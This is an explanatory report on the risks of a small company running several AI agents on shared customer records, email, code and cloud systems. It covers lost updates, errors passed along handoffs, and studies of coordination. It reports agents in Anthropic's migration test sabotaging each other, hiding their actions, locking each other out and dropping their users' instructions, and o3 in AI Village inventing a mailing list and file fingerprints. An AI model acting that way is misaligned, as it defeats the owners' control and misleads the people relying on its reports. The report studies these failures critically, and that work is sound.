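# Running several autonomous AI agents in a small company: the operational risks of marketing, outreach and code deployment agents

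## What does a small company take on when it runs several AI agents?

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop. The model plans a step, acts through a tool, receives the result and continues until it marks the task as done. A small company can now use one agent for marketing, another for outreach to prospective customers and a third for code deployment, the release of new software to users. Agents that share a company's customer records, email domain, code and cloud account can undo each other's work, pass on mistakes and act faster than a few people can check, even when each agent does its own job adequately.

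### What an agent is, and what changes with several

A language model on its own only produces text. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, describes two layers of software around the model. The harness runs in a loop, turning the model's text into actions and the outcomes back into text. The scaffold supplies the tools, which are functions such as sending an email, editing a record or running a command. Most tools also need a credential, which is a key or login that lets its holder act on a system.

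Suppose someone tells an outreach agent to write to every customer whose free trial ended last week. The model proposes a search of the customer database, and the harness runs it with the agent's credential and returns fourteen names. Two of these customers have open complaints, so the model leaves them out, drafts messages to the other twelve and calls the email tool once for each. One message bounces, and the model looks for a newer address. Nobody specified these steps in advance, and nothing in the loop limits the agent's access to what the task requires. If the credential also permits deleting customer records, only the wording of the instructions and the model's compliance with them prevent a deletion.

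A fixed automated workflow follows steps that a person chose in advance. It might send a welcome email to everyone who fills in a form, wait three days and send another, even if the person has complained about the first. A mistake in it repeats the same way every time, and someone can find it by reading the steps. In an agent, the model chooses the next step as it goes. According to *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025), this lets an agent handle more variety, but often makes it less reliable and its actions harder to interpret. A product is an agent if its model chooses the steps this way, whatever the product is called.

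When a company runs several agents, they can affect each other. The 2026 report by Reid and colleagues treats agents as a multi-agent system if they can affect what each other does or knows, whether through messages or just a shared file. A marketing agent and an outreach agent that never message each other still form such a system if the marketing agent labels a customer "lapsed" and the outreach agent uses that label to choose recipients.

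When the same researchers consulted industry in mid-2026, they had yet to see an organisation deliberately connect agents across several business functions. Agents instead interacted through shared documents, calendars and code. The researchers' contacts worked at online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and startups that supply agents, so these findings mostly don't describe very small firms. Still, accidental interactions are probably more likely where everyone works in the same few systems.

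Reid and colleagues wrote in 2025 that agents that are safe individually may not be safe together. For example, one email per customer per week is a sensible rule for a marketing agent or an outreach agent, but a customer contacted by both gets two emails a week.

### An example company of eight people

A hypothetical company sells appointment software to veterinary practices. Its staff are a founder who also handles sales, two engineers, one marketer, three customer support staff and one person who runs the accounts and the office. The company uses three AI agents.

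The marketing agent edits the website, manages the mailing lists and runs advertisements. The outreach agent reads customer records, writes to prospects and reads their replies. The deployment agent merges code changes into the company's main copy, updates the database to match, and releases the result to production, the live system that customers use.

Between them, these agents use four shared systems, meaning systems that two or more agents can read or change. The customer database serves both the product and sales. The email domain carries all the company's mail, and its reputation with the large mail providers depends on that mail. The code repository holds the software and its history, and the cloud account holds the rented servers and storage that everything runs on.

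| Shared system | Marketing agent | Outreach agent | Deployment agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer database | Reads contact details; changes mailing lists and labels | Reads whole records; changes notes and sales status | Reads and changes everything, including the structure of the tables |
| Email domain | Sends newsletters | Sends individual messages; reads replies | Sends no mail, but can change the domain's settings |
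| Code repository | Reads and changes the website's pages | No access | Reads and changes all code |
| Cloud account | Uploads images and pages | No access | Reads and changes servers, storage and backups |

The deployment agent has the widest reach, some of it unintended. It has no reason to email anyone, but the domain's settings are in the cloud account, so a wrong change there could stop email for the other two agents and all eight people. The marketing agent has limited access to all four systems. The outreach agent has access to only two, but it is the one that reads messages from strangers every day. This is the best case, before permission creep, the gradual growth of an agent's access beyond what its work requires.

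A larger firm running the same three agents with the same access might cope better. Large organisations separate duties so that nobody can both start and approve a consequential action, and Reid and colleagues list this among the old practices that organisations can extend to agents. A company of eight people can't separate many duties. In the example company, one engineer looks after the cloud account, the passwords and the deployment agent, so she would both instruct that agent and approve its work, and nobody approves it when she is on holiday. The company has no security team, and supervising agents takes time from the eight employees' other work.

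The marketer and the support staff share one account on the customer database because the vendor charges per user, and the marketing agent uses it too. If a record changes overnight, the history shows only the shared name, so any of the five could have made the change.

The marketing agent came as a feature of the mailing software, the founder rents the outreach agent from a sales-software firm, and the engineers assembled the deployment agent themselves. Each agent has its own screen for reviewing its work, and no single screen shows the work of all three.

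The example is invented, but its weaknesses are common. *The Integrator Advantage* (2026), a position paper on agents in small and medium-sized companies, describes firms with labour shortages and fragmented information systems that already run separate platforms for customer records, documents, support tickets and email. *Empowering SMEs in the age of AI* (Bianchini, Lasheras Sancho and Larraín Aylwin, 2026), an OECD paper, reports on a survey of about 2,000 small and medium-sized firms in twelve countries. The survey found that 46 per cent had no security measures or only minimal ones, and that only a small minority regularly reviewed who had access to what.

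Those percentages are rough. Online platforms recruited the firms from their own customers, and the averages weight every country equally, so 23 American replies count as much as 1,376 Japanese ones. Firms that sell through online platforms are presumably more comfortable with digital tools than most, which suggests that firms in general are doing no better than the percentages indicate.

### Who can change the agents

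A small company's one advantage is that its founder can change any of the three agents without another company's permission. Reid and colleagues name this advantage and describe its limit in the Australian report of August 2026. They sort deployments into three tiers by the minimum governance that any two interacting agents share.

- **Singular governance:** one organisation deploys every agent, sets its goals and permissions, and has authority over the whole system.
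- **Federated governance:** several organisations run agents in a shared environment, such as a marketplace, under rules that they agree between them or that a mediating party sets. Each controls its own agents and nobody else's.
- **Open environments:** agents meet with no central authority over them. The default is distrust, and a careful organisation contains and verifies every interaction.

A company's tier depends on where it chooses to operate, not on its technical skill. On their own, the three agents in the example fall under singular governance. If the founder learns that two of them are writing to the same customers, she can change both that afternoon. If one of her agents had the same problem with another firm's agent in a marketplace, she could change only her own and would have to persuade the other firm or the marketplace to act on the other agent.

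Renting an agent does not by itself change this. Reid and colleagues treat a company and the vendor that runs an agent for it as jointly deploying one agent, and they define singular governance by authority over the system, which doesn't require carrying out every control oneself. The founder can rewrite the rented agent's instructions, narrow its credentials or cancel the contract, but she can't repair the vendor's harness and may have to wait for the vendor to do it.

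The report also warns that companies may wrongly place themselves in this tier. When a customer or supplier uses an agent, such as an AI browser or a personal assistant built on the open-source framework OpenClaw, that agent joins a system that was built to deal with humans. The company does not control that agent, so the failures of the federated and open tiers become possible.

In the example, this happens when the outreach agent writes to a veterinary practice and the practice manager's assistant software answers. The two agents are then negotiating a discount without common rules. The founder may never find out, because the reply looks like any other email. She still has authority over her own three agents, but no longer over everything that affects what they do.

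### How many small companies do this

Nobody seems to have a good count of the small companies that run AI agents. National surveys mostly ask about AI in general, so a firm where one person drafts letters with a chatbot counts as a user. *AI Adoption Research*, from Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), did ask about agents. It surveyed 3,500 firms with at least five employees by telephone between February and May 2025. Sixteen per cent used some form of AI, and 7 per cent of those used agentic AI, or roughly one firm in ninety overall. These figures are well over a year old, and the field changes quickly.

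More recent figures cover AI use in general. In June 2026 Britain's Office for National Statistics (ONS) found that 28 per cent of businesses with fewer than ten employees were using at least one AI technology, compared with 49 per cent of those with 250 or more. Its list of technologies includes language models and image tools but doesn't list agents separately. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) put overall use among American businesses at between 17 and 20 per cent from December 2025 to May 2026.

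*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, reports that among American firms that used AI in some business function, 52 per cent used it in sales and marketing and 41 per cent in information technology. Firms therefore already apply AI of some kind to the kinds of work the three example agents do.

The OECD survey comes closest to describing the companies this report covers. Bianchini and colleagues classed three quarters of the AI-using firms as novices with simple off-the-shelf tools. Only 5 per cent combined complex and tailored AI in specific functions, and a further 3.6 per cent did so across the organisation. These shares are upper limits for agent use, since that category includes agents but a firm can have tailored AI without them.

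*How are AI agents used?* (2026) tracked 177,436 tools built for the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to other software. Over sixteen months, tools that can make changes, rather than only read data, rose from 27 to 65 per cent of downloads. This suggests that people who connect an agent today are more likely than before to let it make changes. A download may come from a hobbyist or a bank, so the figures do not show how many small companies use these tools.

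### SaaStr, a company that reports on itself

SaaStr, a small company that runs conferences and publishes advice for people who build and sell business software, has described its agents in unusual detail. It reports having about three staff, who work with about six agents every day, and says its total number of agents peaked near 30 and has since fallen towards 20. According to Pplware's *Chega de contratar humanos*, a Portuguese article based on a Business Insider report, SaaStr had one agent in production in May 2025, two salespeople left during its annual conference, and the company began adding agents in June.

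The table gives the main agents in SaaStr's account, with the work that the company keeps away from each.

| Agent | Work | What SaaStr keeps from it |
|---|---|---|
| 10K | Forecasts revenue, runs a newsletter to about 450,000 people, builds advertising campaigns, sends invoices | Publishing advertisements and newsletter segments, which a person does |
| Annie | Runs the conference website, the agenda and most emails to attendees | The main contact database |
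| QBee | Collects material from about 150 sponsors and answers their questions | The relationship with the largest sponsors |
| Amelia AI | Answers website visitors, books sales meetings, applies discounts | Buyers who are ready to sign |
| Agentforce | Writes to prospects whom sales staff never followed up | Every other task |
| Ava | Writes to past sponsors, customers and attendees | Building its own list of recipients |
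| Monaco | Finds companies that resemble past sponsors and writes to them | Nothing stated |
| Claude, connected to the coding platform Replit | Manages software builds across the other agents | Nothing stated |

This setup closely resembles the example company's. 10K and Annie do marketing, the four agents from Amelia AI to Monaco do outreach or answer prospects, and Claude works on the code. The agents also share a large system. According to Salesforce's *SaaStr events run on agentic support*, more than 20 of them read and write the same Salesforce customer records directly.

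SaaStr makes large claims about its agents' results. At the start of the year, SaaStr (2026) claimed that it was making the same revenue with 1.2 people in sales and marketing instead of ten, and its founder, Jason Lemkin, repeated the figure in *This Week in B2B + AI*. For one conference, SaaStr credits Amelia AI with 614 sales meetings and over $1 million in closed sales, at an average price of about $85,000. That is about a dozen sales, so most of the meetings had not produced one. Salesforce repeats the number of meetings in its own publicity, beside a total of $2.7 million closed with its Agentforce product. SaaStr's figure for Ava is over $1 million in a heading but $500,000 in the text beneath it.

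These figures should be treated with caution because nearly everyone who repeats them has something to sell. SaaStr earns money from tickets and sponsorship, and its sponsors include software companies. Its May 2026 conference programme listed a live demonstration of its own agents for the same day as the sponsors' exhibition. SaaStr also put its founder on stage with the chief executive of Replit, whose platform it uses to build some of its agents. Salesforce supplies several of the agents and uses SaaStr as a success story, for instance in its webinar *Real Results with AI Agents*, which advertises a 72 per cent open rate for one agent's emails. The press coverage adds little checking, since Pplware's article repeats what the founder told a podcast and what SaaStr's chief AI officer wrote in an email.

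Even if revenue did hold steady, the claim doesn't show how much the agents contributed, because there is no similar company that kept its ten salespeople to compare with. SaaStr's accounts of what its agents do and what went wrong with them are more useful. They are specific, and a company that profits from enthusiasm for agents has less reason to invent failures than successes, although candid stories also help attract people to its conferences.

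SaaStr's staff count also understates the work involved, because it leaves out help from Salesforce. Salesforce's engineers spent two weeks working with SaaStr's chief AI officer to build an agent for its London conference, and SaaStr gives Salesforce's email-delivery specialists part of the credit for its newsletter results. A company of eight that rents its agents on ordinary terms should not count on such help.

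## How do agents interfere with each other on shared systems?

Agents that share a system can spoil, undo or block each other's work in three ways. Two agents may change the same record, so that one change erases the other. They may act on different versions of the facts, such as an old price and a new one. Or two people may have given them contradictory instructions.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a report from the Cooperative AI Foundation, distinguishes miscoordination from conflict. Agents miscoordinate when they fail to work together despite having compatible goals, and they come into conflict when their goals differ. *Institutional AI* (2026), a paper on collusion between AI agents in markets, explains that the distinction rests on the agents' incentives. Agents that erase each other's changes or act on outdated facts are miscoordinating, which better software can often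 prevent. Contradictory instructions from two people cause conflict, and software can't decide whose instructions should take priority.

### How one agent erases another's change

In an invented case from the example company, the marketing agent is changing the label on a contact, a vet whose free trial has ended. Meanwhile, the vet writes to the outreach agent and asks for no more email. The database gives the record a new version number each time an agent saves it.

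| Time | What happens | Record afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 9:00:00 | The marketing agent reads the record | Version 7: subscribed, label "trial" |
| 9:00:20 | The outreach agent marks the vet as unsubscribed | Version 8: unsubscribed, label "trial" |
| 9:00:45 | The marketing agent changes the label in its old copy and saves the whole copy | Version 9: subscribed, label "lapsed" |
| Next day | The marketing agent sends the newsletter to all subscribers | The vet gets another email |

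Both agents followed their instructions, and neither received an error message. Database engineers call this a lost update.

Ordinary programs can lose updates too, but they usually read and save a record within milliseconds, so another change rarely happens in between. A language model may take seconds or minutes to produce its next step. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that this delay makes an old database problem common for agents. The gap in the table lasts 45 seconds, 4,500 times as long as a 10-millisecond gap.

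### Version checks, locks and single owners

With a version check, the marketing agent's tool saves the record only if it is still at version 7. The record is now at version 8, so the database rejects the change. The agent then reads the record again, finds the unsubscribe and adds its label to the new copy. This means the model has to process that contact a second time. The unsubscribe is still lost if the tool responds to the rejection by looking up the new version number and resubmitting the old copy.

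A lock on a record makes other agents wait. If the marketing agent locks a contact's record before reading it, the outreach agent can't save an unsubscribe request there until the marketing agent has finished. No updates are lost, but the wait lasts as long as the marketing agent's model takes to finish, and an agent that crashes may leave the record locked until a time limit expires. Two agents can also deadlock when each has locked a record the other needs, so neither can continue.

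The third remedy is to give each field a single owner. Only the outreach agent may change the subscription status, only the marketing agent may change the label, and each agent's tool sends just its own field, so both changes survive. However, someone has to divide the fields in advance, and an agent that needs to change another agent's field must ask that agent or a person.

A single owner is probably the best choice for this record, since the label and the subscription status have no reason to affect each other. An unsubscribe could have an even stricter rule that lets any agent set it but only a person clear it. The company will have to build such rules into its database permissions or tools. According to *S-Bus* (2026), none of three common frameworks for building agents (LangGraph, AutoGen and CrewAI) lets one agent own a piece of shared data.

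In *CoAgent*, Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured the overhead of locks and version checks. They built ten pairs of conflicting tasks, five in a simulated office with customer records, calendars and email, and five on a live server cluster. They ran each pair ten times under each method. They counted a result as correct if it matched what the two agents would have produced by working one after the other, in either order.

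When both agents worked at once without protection, only 13 per cent of trials were correct. Locks made the results far more reliable but saved almost no time, because the agents read widely at the start, locked whatever they read and then deadlocked, on average 0.81 times per trial. Version checks were slower than running one agent after the other and used 83 per cent more tokens, the units of text by which vendors usually charge.

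These results are probably worse than the example company would see. The experiment's version check covered everything an agent had read, and a single clash made the agent restart its task. With a check on a single contact record, the agent would redo only its work on that record. Lyu and colleagues also chose every pair of tasks because the two would clash, so most pairs of ordinary tasks should do much better than 13 per cent.

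Their own method notifies an agent when something it has read changes, and the agent repairs the affected part of its work. This was 1.4 times as fast as having agents take turns, and its correctness was within about 5 per cent. However, it relies on being able to undo each change, which is impossible with a sent email. A company with three agents may do better to have them take turns on the same records, even though this is slower.

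### When agents work from different facts

Giving each resource a single owner prevents overwriting, but an agent can still act on outdated information. In one of the server tasks that Lyu and colleagues ran, one agent repaired services that were running a faulty version of some software, while another made a test copy of one of those services. The copying agent read the faulty version before the repair. The repairing agent had listed the services before the copy existed, so it never fixed the copy. Although the agents never changed the same thing and both reported success, the faulty copy was ready to receive customers at the next release.

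The same can happen with a newsletter. Suppose the marketing agent compiles its recipient list at 9:00, a customer unsubscribes at 9:05, and the newsletter goes out at 9:10. The customer still receives it because the list predates the unsubscribe, even though the customer's record is correct. To prevent this, the agent's tool has to check the record again immediately before sending.

Agents from different vendors can hold conflicting information for much longer. SaaStr, the conference company with about three staff, says its agents don't talk to each other (SaaStr, 2026), so when it ran a ticket promotion in early 2026, someone had to brief five agents by hand. Its marketing agent, 10K, had proposed the promotion and was pressing for advertisements to start while staff were still briefing the others. Until they finished, an agent that answered buyers could have quoted the old price.

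SaaStr also found no product that could manage all its agents in one place. Only one employee knew which sales agent was supposed to write to whom, and she had not written this down. If she were away, two agents could easily approach the same person.

In another account of its agents, SaaStr reports that agents with overlapping work gave conflicting answers to the same question. Staff found these harder to reconcile than two conflicting spreadsheets because both agents sounded confident. SaaStr reduced the number of agents for this reason. It doesn't say how often the answers conflicted or what the errors cost, so we can't tell from its account how serious the problem is.

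SaaStr has adopted two of the obvious remedies. Only 10K may email the full contact list. Whenever staff update one of the company's own agents, they also send the information to Amelia AI, the agent that answers website visitors.

Cutting the number of agents helps disproportionately, because the number of pairs falls faster. A group of *n* agents contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so three agents make 3 pairs, twenty make 190 and thirty make 435. The number of pairs that can interfere may be lower, because two agents that share nothing can't interfere with each other. In the example company, all three pairs share at least the customer database.

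### Two coding agents on the same software

Most measurements of interference come from laboratory experiments with coding agents, because automated tests can check whether two changes work together. Programmers usually give each agent its own copy of the code and merge the copies afterwards, which helps. Yang and colleagues cite the CAID system, which scored 63.3 per cent when its agents had separate copies and 55.5 per cent when they did not, compared with 57.2 per cent for a single agent. But separate copies only postpone a clash until the merge, and a company can't give each agent its own copy of the live customer database.

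*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested two agents working on the same software, each adding one feature, across 652 pairs of features. The agents could message each other, but each saw only its own assignment. With GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, in about 25 per cent of cases both features worked after the agents' code was merged, roughly half the success rate of a single agent that built both.

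The agents spent up to a fifth of their steps on messages, which reduced edits to the same lines but didn't significantly raise the success rate. In one case the agents agreed on exactly which lines each would edit, but never discussed what values their code should use. Similarly, in *When Agents Coordinate* (2026), teams of coding agents discussed how to round numbers in every run of one failing task but never settled it, because the rounding rule belonged to neither of two agents' parts of the code.

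Khatua and colleagues also tested larger groups on 46 of the tasks. The success rate fell from 68.6 per cent with two agents to 46.5 per cent with three and 30 per cent with four. This drop was smaller than it would have been if each pair of agents had failed independently at the two-agent rate. Four agents make six pairs, so only about 10 per cent of the tasks would then have succeeded.

Newer models have narrowed the gap between paired and single agents. In May 2026 an update from the same project, CooperBench (2026), reported results for GPT-5.5 with agents that could also exchange code. Two equal partners succeeded in 51 per cent of cases and a single agent in 56 per cent. A team in which one agent led and combined the work reached 61 or 62 per cent, depending on its rules. The equal partners were the fastest, but saved only 24 seconds on a task that took a single agent just under four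 minutes.

Some of these tasks were faulty. *Relic* (2026) audited the benchmark and rejected 183 of the 652 pairs, often because the tests demanded something that the assignment had not mentioned. Without those pairs, the scores rise to 59 per cent for equal partners, 66 per cent for a single agent and 74 per cent for a led team. The audit has a conflict of interest because *Relic* proposes a competing way to organise agents, but the three arrangements rank in the same order with or without the rejected pairs.

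The CooperBench agents knew they had a partner, but in a small company, an engineer and a marketer may each send an agent to work on the website without telling each other. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tested this situation. In some pairs of requests, the two called for incompatible edits to the same code, although a careful programmer could satisfy both. Other pairs required two pieces of code to fit together. The table gives the percentage of cases in which Claude Opus 4.8 satisfied both requests.

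| Arrangement | Clashing edits | Pieces that must fit |
|---|---|---|
| One agent with both requests | 62 | 86 |
| Two agents, one after the other | 54 | 77 |
| Two at once, unaware of each other | 16 | 57 |
| Two at once, each told that the other exists | 26 | 60 |
| Two at once, able to send messages | 20 | 63 |
| Two at once, with messages and each other's full request | 56 | 83 |

Telling an agent that others were working alongside it made no statistically significant difference. Having agents take turns recovered most of the loss on clashing edits and cost about the same as having them work at once. Mediratta and colleagues consider turns impractical for an organisation with hundreds of agents, but a company with three can easily use them. *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (2026) also favours planning the order of work, arguing that agents work within seconds and a warning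 after a clash comes too late.

Sharing the full requests worked about as well as taking turns, although on clashing edits it used more than twice as many tokens. The example company could do this simply by giving the deployment agent a copy of the marketer's website instructions to the marketing agent.

When agents took turns on tasks with clashing edits, the second agent overwrote the first agent's work in 23 per cent of handoffs. Across both kinds of task, showing the second agent the history of earlier edits doubled overwrites from 15 to 30 per cent. The history recorded who had changed what, but not the request behind each change. Judging by the transcripts, agents seem to have compared the earlier edits with their own request and replaced them as failed attempts.

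### Teams of 10 to 80 agents

*Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (Anthropic, August 2026) describes a much larger coding project. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had teams of 10 to 80 agents build a text-based fantasy game. Each agent had its own virtual machine, a computer simulated in software, and all the agents shared a forum and a code repository. Each team ran for 12 hours on one of five Claude models. Some teams had fixed roles or a chief executive, but this made little difference, and all the games were bad.

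Anthropic measured what share of proposed changes the agents merged into the main code and how much each agent worked in files that other agents had written. The merged share fell as teams grew, most steeply for the two oldest models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. Their 80-agent teams opened 876 and 980 proposals and completed few of them. Many of the proposals conflicted with each other, and the agents then abandoned them.

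Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents merged most of their proposed changes, largely because they kept to their own files. Sonnet 5 was the only model whose agents both worked in shared files and merged most of their changes. Giving each agent its own files is a reasonable policy for a small company, but it fails when one agent's work depends on another's, such as when the marketing agent's sign-up page feeds the deployment agent's database.

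In an early version of the project, 30 agents started at the same time, and 18 of them chose the same name for their branch, a separate line of work in the repository. Copies of one model tend to make the same choice in similar situations. In another of Anthropic's tests, this led them to flood a shared job queue with requests. The example company's three agents have different jobs, so identical choices are less likely. But two rented agents may run on the same model without the company knowing, and both might choose to write to the same prospect on the same morning.

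### When the instructions contradict each other

Suppose the marketer tells the marketing agent to keep a spring discount on the pricing page. An engineer who doesn't know about the discount tells the deployment agent to make the page match the prices in the billing system. Each agent sees a price that conflicts with its instructions and changes it, so the price may switch back and forth all night. A version check doesn't prevent this, because each agent reads the latest version before changing it, and making the agents take turns only slows the cycle.

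Anthropic tested a more extreme version of this, inspired by something it had seen in real use. Three agents running the same model each received an order to rewrite the same backend, the part of an application that runs on a server, in a different programming language. No agent knew at first that the others existed. Anthropic ran 120 of these four-hour episodes for each model.

Agents on every model soon treated the others' changes as deliberate obstruction. They sabotaged each other's work, protected their own and sometimes hid what they were doing. Anthropic sorted the endings into four kinds: one agent won by force, locking the others out; all but one gave up; all three agreed to a truce; or time ran out before they reached a settlement.

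With Mythos 5, 98 per cent of episodes ended in a truce, while with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most ended by force or not at all. In the better episodes, agents worked out that the others had conflicting orders rather than hostile aims, removed their sabotage and asked for a person to decide.

Agents that settle a conflict among themselves may still reach the wrong result for the company. In several Mythos 5 episodes, the agents held a contest to see which version of the backend ran fastest, and the losers abandoned their users' instructions. In one, the agent writing in Rust proposed the contest partly because Rust was likely to win. Nobody had asked the agents to choose the company's programming language, and speed may not have been the users' main concern.

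### Why better models don't settle the matter

Mythos 5 had the best record in the migration test, so more capable models don't necessarily behave worse. Anthropic argues that skill at the task and skill at working with others don't reliably improve together. In some episodes, Mythos agents locked the others out before reversing this and agreeing to a truce. A more capable agent can do more damage before it stops, and a company that checks its agents once a day would probably discover the damage only afterwards.

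Other experiments also show no simple ranking of models. *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026) gave agents a shared store of notes but no instruction to coordinate. It found that OpenAI's cheapest model coordinated in 45 of 49 trials, and Google's more expensive Pro model in none. The models differed mainly in whether their agents wrote anything in the store for others to read. When Mediratta and colleagues compared seven combinations of model and software on the same clashing tasks, all of them scored between 16 and 28 per cent when the agents were unaware of each other.

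Some failures don't come from poor reasoning. The agent that copied the faulty service had read the server correctly, but the server changed afterwards. Lyu and colleagues conclude that no stronger model would have acted differently. A better model can make better use of a message about a change, and may recognise a contradictory order sooner, but it can't account for a change it has no way of learning about.

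### How closely this resembles a small company

In both Anthropic's migration test and the example company, trouble starts when different people give separate instructions, the agents share a system without knowing about each other, and nobody watches for hours. The test is otherwise much harsher. It gave three agents conflicting orders for the same backend, so no result could satisfy all three. The agents also had enough control of the server to lock each other out, which only the deployment agent has in the example company.

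The test also used copies of one model, and that model's vendor ran and reported the experiment. Agents from different vendors might recognise each other's behaviour less easily, or might have fewer ways to interfere. No experiment described here tested a marketing, an outreach and a deployment agent together on a company's real systems, so the percentages can't predict how often such agents will interfere. They are more useful for comparing arrangements, and the results mostly favour having agents take turns, giving shared work a single owner, and giving each agent the other's full instructions.

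Unlike the agents in the migration test, the founder can settle a contradiction as soon as she hears of it. She could tell each agent to stop and ask a person when something reverses its change a second time. An agent may fail to follow that instruction, so having the tool count the reversals and block the next change is safer.

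## How do mistakes pass from one agent to another?

Agents can spread errors through handoffs even when they never edit each other's work. In a handoff, one agent passes a task, fact or file to another, which usually treats it as correct. The second agent then builds on any mistake the first one made, or on any false statement that a stranger planted in an incoming email.

In the example company, the deployment agent finishes a new feature, text-message reminders for pet owners. It puts the feature on staging, the copy of the product that the engineers use for testing, and writes "Text reminders deployed" in a shared file of product news. The marketing agent reads the file and announces the feature in the newsletter. The outreach agent reads the newsletter and promises text reminders to eleven prospects.

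The note was accurate to an engineer, since engineers also speak of deploying software to staging. The marketing agent took it to mean that customers could use the feature. The outreach agent then relied on a published newsletter, which looks more trustworthy than a note in a file but in this case was based only on the note. Version checks and locks wouldn't have helped, because every agent read the latest information and none overwrote anything.

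### How errors add up along a chain

Suppose a piece of work passes through five steps, and each step succeeds 95 per cent of the time. If a mistake at one step doesn't change the chance of a mistake at another, the chance that all five succeed is 0.95⁵, or about 77 per cent. With ten steps, the chance falls to about 60 per cent.

Errors are unlikely to be independent when agents share a model, because the same ambiguous note tends to mislead them in the same way. This makes the whole chain more likely to succeed than if the errors were independent. If each of the five steps succeeded 95 per cent of the time and they all failed on the same occasions, the chain would also succeed 95 per cent of the time.

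A reviewing agent catches fewer mistakes when it has the same blind spots as the agent it checks. Suppose one agent makes a mistake in 5 per cent of cases and a second agent reviews its work. If the reviewer misses 5 per cent of those mistakes, one case in 400 goes out wrong. If shared blind spots cause it to miss half of the mistakes, one case in 40 goes out wrong.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models give the same wrong answer. On one public leaderboard, 71 models had answered 14,042 questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with the 33 per cent expected from random picking. Random picking is a weak baseline, because some wrong options are more tempting than others, for people too. Even so, a reviewer that chooses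 the same wrong answer as the agent it is checking will not catch the error.

Renting agents from different vendors gives only limited protection against shared errors. After adjusting for accuracy, two models from the same company agreed on errors only about 2 percentage points more often than other pairs on this leaderboard. More accurate models shared more of their errors. One model from Google and one from the software company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

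Those models date from 2025 or earlier, but newer evidence supports the same conclusion. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. At least one model had the right answer 98.4 per cent of the time, but the vote did not always select it. The study covers only Colombian law, and models may agree less often on wrong answers in other subjects.

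### The list of 93 people

The clearest public case of an error spreading between agents comes from AI Village, a project in which several agents pursue a goal together for two hours a day. Each has its own computer and internet access, and they talk in a group chat that visitors can join. In May 2025 they set out to write a story, *Resonance*, and celebrate it in person with 100 people.

According to AI Village's *The Story of the World's First AI-Organized Event*, OpenAI's o3 invented a mailing list of 93 people for no apparent reason. It told Claude Sonnet 3.7 to look the list up. Sonnet treated this as an instruction to create the list and made an empty file named "RESONANCE-Mailing-List-Export-93".

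Sonnet, o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4 then spent four days trying to recover the contacts, even though several people repeatedly told them that the list had never existed. According to AI Digest's *Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person*, a timeline with daily entries written by a language model, o3 also reported digital fingerprints (codes computed from a file's contents) for files that weren't there.

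Opus eventually tried to rebuild the list from its own mailbox, but its version contained only the agents and the project's help desk. Sonnet's version also had the addresses of three venues, and o3 added some media outlets. After four days the agents gave up and accepted that there had never been a list. Twenty-three people came to the event on 18 June.

The agents' memories help explain why the correction took so long. These agents write notes to themselves between sessions, and the organisers found that the other agents tended to accept o3's claims and record them as facts. In a similar episode ten days later, the agents believed they had lost responses to a sign-up form. An organiser told them that one of them had probably made this up and all of them had then saved it to memory.

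Asterisk's *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* describes how agents' notes lose the evidence behind them. Within a session, an agent can check a claim against its record of what it did, but after enough summaries only the conclusion is left, and the next agent takes it as given. In one case, an agent therefore had to weigh a visitor's chat message against several stored memories and a file whose name contained the right number.

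In AI Village's *What Do We Tell the Humans?*, the organisers guess that o3 invented the list because it tended to fill gaps with made-up placeholders and to assume that it was in charge. The case shows how an invented fact can spread, but not how often this happens, and all four models date from the first half of 2025. A company in the same position should tell the agents about the false entry and also delete it from every agent's memory. A program that counted the contacts in the file would have exposed the error on the first day by returning zero.

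### Free text and forms

In the reminders example, the deployment agent sent its message as free text. It could instead fill in a form, and software could check each field before the marketing agent receives anything.

| Field | Entry | Rule that the software applies |
|---|---|---|
| Feature | Text-message reminders | Must match a name on the product list |
| Status | Staging | Must be "staging" or "production"; only "production" goes to marketing |
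| Source | Release record 412 | Must be a record that exists |
| Date | 5 October 2026 | Must be within the last seven days |

The form catches the original mistake because the deployment agent can no longer answer "deployed". It has to choose between staging and production, and the software holds the handoff if the agent chooses staging or leaves the field empty. The source lets a person or program look up the claim, and the date stops an agent from announcing something based on an old note.

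A correctly completed form can still be false. If the agent enters "production" because its last command reported success, the form passes every rule even if that status is wrong. The form also leaves out anything it has no field for, such as the fact that a feature works only for customers on the most expensive plan. And if the engineers withdraw the reminders the next morning, the form stays valid for six more days. The company can prevent the wrong status by having software, not the model, fill in that field from the release record.

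*Maat* (2026) proposes checks of this kind between agents. Its fixed rules look for missing fields and for names and values that change from one handoff to the next, which would catch an agent that changed a 14-day trial to a 40-day one. The paper describes the rules as covering the known types of failure in concept, but doesn't claim to solve those failures.

### Do later agents correct earlier ones?

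The 77 per cent figure holds only if no later step corrects an earlier mistake. In *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*, Barrak (2025) tested this with chains of three agents. A planner proposed an answer to a multiple-choice question, an executor answered the question after seeing the proposal, and a critic reviewed the result. The models were GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and a version of Claude that the paper calls 3.5 Sonnet in one place and Sonnet 4 in others.

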